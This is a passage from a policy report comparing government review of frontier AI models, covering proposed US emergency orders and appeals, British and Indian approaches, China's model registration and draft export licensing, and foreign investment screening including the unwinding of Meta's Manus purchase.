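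Under the FRONTIER Act, restrictions expire unless the government acts in time. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most and a final order after 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding based on current facts. This prevents an emergency measure from becoming permanent through neglect, but it could also lift the restriction on a dangerous model because officials missed a deadline.

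### Training and use inside the company

The compulsory test in OpenAI's blueprint would apply only to models nearing public release. The blueprint would also have certified outside assessors periodically check internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers a developer once it takes steps to start a large training run, so officials could demand material early, but the bill's only prohibition applies to release.

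The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain publicly how they decide whether to use a model internally, and to report catastrophic risks that arise from such use. An emergency order under the bill could stop training or internal use, and would by default also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. The bill does not require approval before a training run. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for additional rules on containing models during tests, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

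Amodei's plan comes closest to requiring approval for training. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that developers would assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training it or using it internally. A qualified agency, such as CAISI, would set capability thresholds, and a developer could not train or deploy a model beyond them if its safety measures had not kept up. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no specific thresholds.

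An agency asked to approve a training run in advance would have to rely on the developer's forecast of the model's abilities. It could instead test unfinished versions and halt the run when one crossed a threshold, but this would require continuous access. Amodei's proposal for evaluators with employee-like access, modelled on bank supervision, would help provide that access. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised such access, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully delivered it, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

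The plan separately sets a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend. During that time, a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. If a company finished such a model on 1 March, its researchers would have to wait until 30 April (60 days) or 30 May (90 days) to build the next one with it, but they could use older models in the meantime. A company that produced two such models a year could not use its newest model for this work for 120 to 180 days of the year, so the rule would slow development without stopping it.

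This rule alone would not keep the model from customers, so a competitor might buy access and use the model for its own AI research while the model's developer had to wait. To prevent this, a law would have to bind every frontier developer that used the model. Inspectors would also need a workable way to distinguish safety research from capability research, since better monitoring tools or training methods can serve both.

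Some critics want a much longer delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is shorter than that, Lifland concludes that such a slowdown probably requires an international agreement, and favours pausing AI research and development now to seek one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

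### Appeals

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed appeal procedure of the American designs. If the commerce secretary served a provisional order on 1 September, the developer would have until 11 September to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary would have to present the evidence and prove that it supports the order. The provisional order would expire on 16 October at the latest. A final order issued on 15 October would last until 13 January unless renewed.

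A court could review the order only after it became final, apart from claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to move quickly. But the order would normally stay in force during the case, and the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that favours the government.

The ban on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill it would probably have ended before any ordinary court challenge could begin. The bill would still have helped Anthropic by requiring the secretary to describe the danger with reasonable particularity and state the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic would also have been entitled to notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.

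Officials could avoid these protections by relying on a reason other than imminent catastrophic risk, because the bill bans other methods only when that risk is a substantial part of the government's grounds. A directive that cited Chinese access to a model, or a jailbreak too minor to threaten a catastrophe, might still go through export law. Oddly, the government would then need less justification to act on a smaller danger than on a catastrophic one.

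Anthropic's October draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before anyone could suspend a model. This is closer to the procedure the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman*, so it might better withstand a constitutional challenge, but it could also delay a suspension by days in an emergency. A law could instead let the secretary suspend a model immediately for, say, a week while a judge considered the case.

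The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no appeal procedure. If officials delayed a release because they wanted more data, the developer would have to rely on general administrative law and might struggle to identify a decision to challenge.

### India, Britain and the 21 countries

On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get explicit government approval before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Start-ups and investors protested, and a minister replied that the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept a duty to label unreliable output. The original advisory set no capability threshold, approval criteria or deadline for the government to reply. It could have covered nearly any company with a chatbot, which made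 it hard to defend as a safety measure.

Britain, by contrast, has an expert body to test models but no law to back it. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, control training and internal use, and restrict or halt deployment. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee a company will act when the government's safety assessment differs from its own. It also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing model weights.

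The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could still make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a developer would have a reason to cooperate only if the British market was worth the trouble of testing. The condition would also do little about model weights that someone had already posted abroad.

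In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for compulsory testing before release, with enough access for outside experts to judge the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). They also suggested a new international body to set standards, check compliance and convene governments when models cross agreed thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, nor did the United States and China, which have direct authority over most leading developers.

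### Would review protect the incumbents?

David Sacks, who left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, is the best-known critic of compulsory review. In August, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called a plan for pre-release testing and approval a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. He predicted long delays that would help China, followed by "pure regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator would come to serve the companies it oversees. Established developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff and have the expertise to influence the standards, but a newcomer may have neither the money nor the expertise.

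Supporters usually reply that the proposals exempt small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. Annual audits would be required from $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. The government could raise these thresholds and the computing threshold, but not lower them. That should reassure start-ups, but it also means an efficient developer might build a dangerous model without ever being covered.

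The cost of compliance alone is unlikely to keep out a serious challenger. Suppose audits and reports cost $6 million over three years. That would be 10% of revenue for a company that had just crossed the lower threshold with $60 million, compared with about 0.1% for a company with $5 billion. But the smaller company would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI, so compliance would add at most 0.6% to its costs.

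Delay is a more serious problem for newcomers. An established developer can keep selling its previous model during a two-month review, whereas a company waiting to launch its first product has nothing to sell. This part of Sacks's argument is strong against Sexton's plan, which would make every frontier model wait for a judgement. A short, enforceable deadline would reduce the harm. OpenAI's proposal to let developers release after a missed deadline would remove the risk of indefinite delay, but would let some models be released untested.

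Other delays would hurt the leading companies most. If a law defined Amodei's "much more capable" model by comparison with the best one on the market, the waiting period would apply to whichever company was ahead and give its competitors time to catch up. A challenger making a large jump would also have to wait if the law instead compared each model with the same company's previous one. Whether the rule protected incumbents would therefore depend largely on which comparison it used.

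Sacks's suspicion of motives has some basis, since these companies are helping to write their own rules. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* makes this point about Anthropic's draft, which set a high bar for government action and would have overridden some state laws. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state rules on frontier safety. Amodei's November essay would leave states free to go further in most areas, which is less favourable to the industry. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to examine it closely, but it does not show that the rule is bad, and Anthropic has asked for powers that officials could use against its own products.

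*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports one alternative from Sacks, who argues that companies can slow down without government permission. Anthropic has done so, postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei responds that one company that refused to take precautions could still endanger the public, so all companies must be required to take them.

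The other alternative is product liability, which lets people harmed by a product claim compensation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers it to an approval regime. Liability avoids a queue for approval and leaves no official in charge of releases, but it works poorly for a disaster whose damages would exceed everything the developer owns. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and the EU will have both once its strict new product liability rules start on 9 December 2026.

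In November Sacks also warned of censorship, predicting that a federal AI department would withhold approval until developers dealt with "disinformation" and dissenting ideas. The FRONTIER Act leaves little room for this, because its emergency powers concern deaths, injuries and property damage, and it excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill tests for broader harms, including the erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, but a bad test result would not block a release. Sacks's warning applies most to a law that combined such broad harms with the power to block releases.

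## Registration and export licensing of models in China

Two state bodies review Chinese AI developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers AI services offered to the public and focuses on the content they produce. Since 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry has required developers to register exports of the most advanced models in advance, and it plans to license those exports.

### Registering a public service

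China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must be assessed and registered. Providers must also protect personal data, respect "core socialist values" and avoid banned content. Because registration depends on a service's possible influence on the public, a basic chatbot may need to register while a far stronger model used only by a company's own staff probably does not.

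If a company offers its own model, it files with the national regulator. If an app only calls a model that another company has already filed, its provider registers with a local office instead. Either way, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) reports 1,245 national filings and 955 local registrations by 31 October, including 133 national filings added in September and October. These figures count services, not models or companies. The regulator did not publish how long applications took or how many failed, so the totals don't show whether registration is quick or easy.

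Enforcement gives a better idea of what officials look for. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a national campaign in 2025 targeted unregistered models. Officials also checked how companies managed training data, kept out illegal content, labelled synthetic media and protected users in sensitive areas such as medicine, finance and services for children. Local penalties that year were mainly for bad content and missing registrations. By June 2025, platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents for breaking the rules.

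The Chinese term for this procedure means "filing", but the procedure works more like a consent right than a notification, because authorities act against services that lack a filing. It offers little protection against the dangers that CAISI and AISI test for, because a model can answer every political question acceptably and still be good at hacking.

### The draft export catalogue

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020, after the United States threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that in June and early July the Commerce Ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the best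 Chinese models. Chinese officials worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China, and they discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence.

In May, legal experts at a roundtable proposed three tiers for open-source AI. Basic tools would need only a filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or within China. The ministry's draft of 16 October is more permissive. It lists 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, the draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for 17 others.

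The bans cover models trained on what China classes as "core data", some tools that write and disguise malicious code, and high-performance agents for defence, central government systems or critical infrastructure. As Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the 23 entries, none concerns a model's ability to help make biological weapons. The American framework under Executive Order 14409 doesn't cover this ability either.

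For frontier developers, the most important entry requires a licence to export the "core technology" of a large model. This includes its weights, source code and architecture, and methods for training it or running it faster. The entry applies if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
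- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Press reports differ on how these tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), for example, describes the size test as applying to models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both read the ministry's list as having a separate entry for such models. On that reading, a model trained entirely on public text could need a licence because of its size alone. The important-data entry has exceptions, including one for models that meet several security conditions and have no more than 0.1% important data in their training material.

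The computing test doesn't affect anyone yet. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by 20 October, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model works on each token, so a model can be very large and still need little computing. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, going by its name, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. This model would reach 10²⁶ operations only after about 175 trillion tokens (10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 billion)), compared with about 7 trillion if all its parameters were active.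 Such models meet the parameter test much earlier, but a developer can avoid it by building a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

The ranking test is the hardest to predict. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any. ChinaTalk lists overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency among the measures that count. Read literally, the test could require a licence for a model solely because it ranks in the world's top ten for safety.

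High usage could also bring cheap models under the licensing rule, even if they are far less capable than the leading ones. etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026) reports that a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 100 trillion tokens in the last full week of November on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, more than the other eight models on its list combined. ChinaTalk found no DeepSeek model above 2 trillion parameters, so DeepSeek might come under the rule because of its popularity.

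### Registration before export

The licensing rules are still a draft. Public comments closed on 15 November, and on 1 December the Korean law firm Yulchon wrote in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) that the final scope had yet to be decided. No final catalogue has appeared since.

A temporary registration duty, however, took effect on the day the ministry published the draft. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses someone abroad to use it, or lets a foreign owner take control of it. The third case would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of the Chinese-founded start-up Manus, which Beijing had already ordered Meta to undo. The duty also covers exports that were under way on 16 October. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty.

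The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. On the form, it gives the recipient, the intended use and the level of secrecy. It is also asked for an explanation if there is no contract, a case that ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. The ministry says it wants to gauge demand for these exports and guard against risks. Registration is a form of notification and does not replace any licence that the existing catalogue requires.

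DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, completed the process within a week. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster wrote that both had registered, published models as open source and authorised their use overseas. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this an approval, but the post describes only completed formalities. The post also said that companies could continue doing business abroad as usual. Investors seem to have been relieved. MiniMax's shares rose nearly 17% the next day, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸兩大AI模型 開放海外授權*, a report from Taiwan.

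Two quick cases reported by a friendly outlet are weak evidence of how the ministry would treat a model it considered dangerous. They do show that for at least the first week, officials did not use registration to stop well-known developers from publishing weights.

### One model, four routes abroad

Once the catalogue is final, the need for an export licence will depend mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the ministry's answers on this point. Developers do not need a licence for customers abroad to use a restricted model through a website, an app or paid online access. Small versions that run on a phone or laptop are also outside the controls. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad, however, is an export.

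The ministry promises an automatic licence for some exports, including open-source releases and installation in the developer's own cloud overseas. Under this licence, the company can export the technology almost immediately after reporting it. Technology that is already public needs no licence.

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has a new model with 2.4 trillion parameters, trained on public text with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer has not yet published anything about the model, and a bank in Malaysia wants to use it.

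| How the bank gets the model | Registration today | Licence under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Paid online access to servers in China | Apparently not required | None |
| Weights that anyone can download | Probably required, as DeepSeek and MiniMax registered | Automatic |
| Weights delivered privately to the bank's data centre | Required, because the bank receives a licence to use them abroad | Ordinary licence, which officials can refuse |
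| Access to the developer's own data centre in Malaysia | Unclear, since the technology stays with the same company | Automatic |

The first route is the easiest for the developer, but it may not suit a bank that doesn't want to send customer records to China. A data centre in Malaysia would solve that problem but would require some paperwork.

The exemption for online access makes sense for safety, because the developer keeps the weights and can cut off a customer who misuses the model. The ministry also says that giving foreigners access to a hosted model does not count as exporting it, which settles a question that American law leaves open.

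The treatment of downloadable weights is much harder to defend on safety grounds. The developer would need an ordinary licence to give the weights to one known bank, but only an automatic one to give them to everyone, including criminals and foreign armies. The ministry says it wants to support open-source development, which has helped Chinese companies win users worldwide. The details of automatic licensing are not yet public, so officials may keep some power to refuse.

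### How developers have responded

Chinese developers became more cautious in the autumn. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent had reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The models posed a real danger. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. When a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer's best chance to limit such harm is before release. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do actual harm.

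It is harder to say how much safer the new models are, because Ding and Anderson report no test scores from before and after the changes. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing material on cyber offence from the training data balanced cost and effectiveness well, but that no method removes the risk completely. Someone with a model's weights and enough computing power could also train it to recover some of what its developer took out.

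Alibaba's decision probably does more to prevent misuse than Tencent's and Moonshot's changes, since Alibaba can watch how customers use a hosted model, but it also restricts legitimate users more. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that businesses can run downloadable models on their own equipment, adapt them and control how their data is handled. Alibaba's customers lose those options for its best model, and outside researchers can no longer inspect it directly. Tencent's and Moonshot's changes removed an ability without necessarily making the models less open.

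Foreign demand for Chinese models doesn't seem to have fallen. etnet reports that the Chinese models on OpenRouter's list processed 166 trillion tokens in the week of 23–29 November, almost 50% more than the week before. But these figures measure online use, which the draft does not restrict, and would not include a customer who wanted Alibaba's weights.

The export draft can explain only part of this caution. Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August, two months before the draft, after carrying out security reviews of the model and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems. American developers had also been restricting their strongest cyber models for months. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies have given up revenue by publishing their weights, so Alibaba may have decided that its best model would earn more as a paid service.

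The draft rules gave Alibaba a reason to publish its weights. Weights that are public before the final rules arrive stay outside the controls, and later open-source releases are supposed to get automatic licences. Alibaba still did not publish them. It may have been responding to what officials said at the summer meetings, which it attended, but there is no public evidence of that.

The case for government influence is stronger for the cuts in cyber ability. The draft would ban exports of certain AI systems that generate malicious code, and automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, not banned ones. Jincheng Tongda and Neal note that the ban depends partly on whether a system could be used against critical infrastructure, defence or central government. A general-purpose model that is very good at hacking might or might not be banned, and a developer can reduce the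 risk by making it worse at hacking. Ding and Anderson report that the changes followed a series of government signals, including the draft, but quote no developer who says the draft was the reason.

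## Government approval of foreign capital and acquisitions

A foreign company can also obtain AI technology by buying the company that developed it, including the model weights, the data and the staff who could build the next version. An investor with a smaller stake may get a board seat or access to technical plans. The United States and China both screen foreign purchases of their technology companies, and both restrict what their own investors may fund abroad.

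### From filing to prohibition

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments and acquisitions. Most filings are voluntary, according to its annual report for 2025. The parties to a deal can submit either a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, which the committee can follow with a 45-day investigation. If the committee then refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide.

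Companies file voluntarily because a cleared deal is normally safe from later review. According to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026), CFIUS can call in any other deal for review, however long ago it closed. ByteDance bought the American app Musical.ly in November 2017 and merged it into TikTok. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. The dispute lasted until early 2026, when a joint venture took over the business and left ByteDance with a 19.9% stake.

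China's rules for screening foreign investment took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that foreign investors must file before taking control of a company in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or internet services. Control includes material influence over a company's decisions, staff or technology, so a minority stake can count as control. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, runs the review office and leads the system jointly with the Commerce Ministry.

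| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Mostly voluntary, compulsory for some deals | Compulsory before a foreigner takes control in a sensitive field |
| Review period | 30 days for a declaration, up to 105 for a notice that reaches the president | Stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, the last extendable |
| Conditions | Security agreement, negotiated or imposed | Conditional clearance, which the investor accepts in writing |
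| Prohibition | By the president, who must announce it | By the review office |
| Closed deal | President can order a sale | Office can order a sale and a return to the earlier state |

China and the United States can each refuse consent to deals under review and order companies to undo closed ones. China's review stages add up to about 21 weeks, compared with 15 for the longest American case.

CFIUS handled 347 cases in 2025. Of the 207 full notices, 114 led to an investigation, according to MyChesCo's *CFIUS Handles 347 Filings as Foreign Deal Scrutiny Stays High*. Clifford Chance (2026) reports that the committee cleared most deals without conditions, though the number it effectively blocked rose. Gaps in government funding paused its deadlines for more than 120 days in total.

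A company that loses a foreign investment review has little recourse in either China or the United States. Chinese law allows no appeal against a screening decision. American courts can't review the president's reasons, but in 2014 a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* contrasts China's silence with the detailed public reasons American authorities gave in the TikTok dispute. That example makes the American system look more open than it usually is, since many of those reasons came from Congress and the Supreme Court under a special 2024 law. In ordinary cases, CFIUS keeps even the existence of a filing confidential.

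### Security agreements and Gulf money

If CFIUS believes it can reduce a risk without blocking the deal, it negotiates a security agreement. These agreements can limit who sees sensitive technology or customer data, require outside audits, and place a government-approved security officer or director in the company. When the Japanese company SoftBank bought the American phone company Sprint in 2013, Sprint had to appoint a government-approved security director to its board. The director oversaw compliance and gave officials a reliable contact on the board without the government owning any shares. Pillsbury reports that CFIUS made fewer agreements in 2025, partly because of the funding gaps, and that the decline fits the administration's policy of speeding up investment.

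A recent AI case involved Cerebras, an American chipmaker, and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. G42 provided more than 80% of Cerebras's revenue and had agreed to buy $335 million of its shares. The two companies notified CFIUS, then changed the deal to non-voting shares and argued that it no longer needed review. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) reports that they asked in September 2024 to withdraw the filing, but uncertainty about the review kept delaying Cerebras's stock market listing. On 31 March 2025 Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

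With non-voting shares, G42 lost its vote but kept its influence as the largest customer. AGBI reports that the US government had already required G42 to cut ties with the Chinese company Huawei and sign its own security agreement to get a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft cleared in 2024.

Gulf investors now fund frontier developers directly. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic at first refused money from the region on security and moral grounds, but later changed its mind. MGX helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. No public record shows whether CFIUS reviewed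 these investments or attached conditions. A small stake without board rights or access to technical information may fall outside CFIUS's powers.

### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

Butterfly Effect makes Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding by coordinating several models. The company is therefore not a frontier developer, but its case is the clearest example of a government reversing an AI acquisition.

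Engineers at a Beijing company built the early version of Manus. In spring 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus's developer, Butterfly Effect, and got a board seat. By the middle of the year, Butterfly Effect had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and was closing its Chinese operations. On 29 December it announced that Manus was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

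The deal closed that month, apparently without a filing in China. On 8 January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on exports, data transfers and investment. In March officials called the two founders to Beijing. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the authorities then barred them from leaving the country. Chambers, citing the Wall Street Journal, says they were advised to stay but not formally banned from leaving. The ministry said it was unaware of the matter. Meta said the deal was lawful. According to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, negotiators also discussed concessions, such as the founders' departure.

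On 27 April the review office prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Its one-sentence decision gave no reasons. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) says this was the first time the authorities had used the 2021 rules to undo a closed deal. It says they probably chose those rules because export and data rules don't let officials reverse a change of ownership, and a merger review would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published explanation.

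The buyer was American and the seller was registered in Singapore, so China's authority over the deal was not obvious. Chambers notes that Chinese law covers "indirect" foreign investment and that the order refers to the Manus "project", not a particular company. On this reading, officials treated the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as a single transfer of a Chinese business. Zhou argues that officials looked at where the technology, staff and data came from. Both accounts are lawyers' inferences from a very short text, so other founders have to guess how strong a company's Chinese origins must be for officials to intervene.

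Undoing the deal took months. Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, but Meta had already integrated the technology and the former investors had already received their money. In July, as Chinese backers moved to buy the company back, Tencent was negotiating to become its largest shareholder (Dina, 2026, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*). *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that on 11 August, 106 days after the order, Manus told some users it would delete data they had generated since the acquisition. Returning shares and deleting files does not remove what Meta's engineers learned in the four months before the order.

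### American money in Chinese developers

Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported that Chinese agencies had told several technology firms, including Moonshot, to reject American capital unless the government explicitly approved it. Quartz adds that StepFun, another AI start-up, received the same guidance, and that officials told ByteDance to get approval before any sale of existing shares to Americans. The reports rely on anonymous sources.

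In May the NDRC said it had never told technology firms they could not accept American investment. It added that foreign capital must obey Chinese law and not harm national security, according to investingLive. This doesn't rule out the reported guidance, which tells companies to ask for approval first, not to refuse the investment. If the reports are right, the guidance goes further than the 2021 rules, which for AI companies cover only investments that give the investor control. Moonshot would need approval even for a 2% American stake, with no published criteria or deadline for the decision.

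The United States also restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, under an outbound investment rule in force since 2 January 2025. The rule bans investment in companies developing systems for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or systems trained with very high compute (generally above 10²⁵ operations). Investors must notify the Treasury about investments involving certain other systems, including those trained with more than 10²³ operations. The rule leaves the remaining investments unrestricted. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, covering both AI and semiconductors.

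On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed replacing these groups with a ban on investing in any Chinese company that develops an AI system. The proposal uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a September executive order that renamed it in government documents. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that the ban would also cover robots and products built on another company's model. The Treasury argues that no single measure can now distinguish advanced models. That is a fair criticism of the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act and several American bills, but the ban would treat a maker of warehouse robots the same way as DeepSeek.

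The proposal also addresses companies that relocate, as Manus did. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing Benchmark's investment because Manus had moved to Singapore. The new rule would consider where a company mainly operates and who directs it, so Washington, like Beijing, would look beyond where a company is registered. An investor who broke the rule could be fined twice the value of the deal, which would be $150 million for a round like Benchmark's, and the Treasury could force the investor to sell (National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)).

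Suppose an American fund wants to buy new shares in a Beijing start-up that trained its model with 10²⁴ operations. At present, the fund would have to notify the Treasury, and the start-up might need Beijing's informal approval. Under the proposal, the fund could not invest even with Beijing's approval. Public comments close on 7 December, and the Treasury must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. China's commerce ministry opposes the plan and has reserved the right to retaliate, according to Reuters' *China urges US to halt proposed expansion of outbound investment curbs* (2026).

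### What these reviews protect

By law, CFIUS reviews a deal "solely" for its effects on national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the outbound rule is meant to stop adversaries from using American investment to develop threatening technologies (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). China has given no reasons for the Manus order, but Zhou thinks officials wanted to keep technology, data and skilled people from an American competitor. Chambers adds that the order protects China's AI industry and is a warning to other founders against selling to foreigners.

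None of these reviews requires tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Limits on an investor's access to technology help safety somewhat, because they make it harder for a foreign state to copy a model's weights and remove the safeguards. But a developer could comply with every term of such an agreement and still release a dangerous model to the public. CFIUS could use its powers to delay that release only if the danger arose from the foreign investment.

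### Effects on funding and on where founders incorporate

Manus survived the order and in October raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped* cites a Bloomberg report that the round might value the company at $4 billion, about twice what Meta paid. The round is weak evidence that such orders are harmless, because investment in AI was booming and Manus had wealthy Chinese backers. According to NDTV, AI companies worldwide had by then raised a record $416.6 billion in 2026, almost double the 2025 total. A start-up without a backer like Tencent might suffer much more from losing its foreign buyers.

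Investors told the Wall Street Journal that the order could deter foreign investment in Chinese technology, and O'Melveny expects fewer cross-border AI deals. No published figures yet show either effect. The Treasury's 100 notifications don't measure either effect, since they exclude investments that people abandoned because of the rule.

There is also no data on whether founders now incorporate in different places. "If you start in China, you stay in China," the consultant Duncan Clark predicted in International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. Founders might instead decide to leave before they write any code, so that there is no Chinese project to protect. Yuyuan Tantian's Chinese commentary *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI* presents the order as no obstacle to companies expanding abroad.

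Other rules would make it hard to attribute any change to the Manus order. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* reports that China's securities regulator is steering companies away from listing through offshore holding companies. Since 1 December, Chinese investors have also had to give at least ten working days' notice of even small non-sensitive investments made through overseas companies they control. The earlier threshold was $300 million, according to Singh's *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows*.

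## Consultation and consent rights in company law and in AI companies

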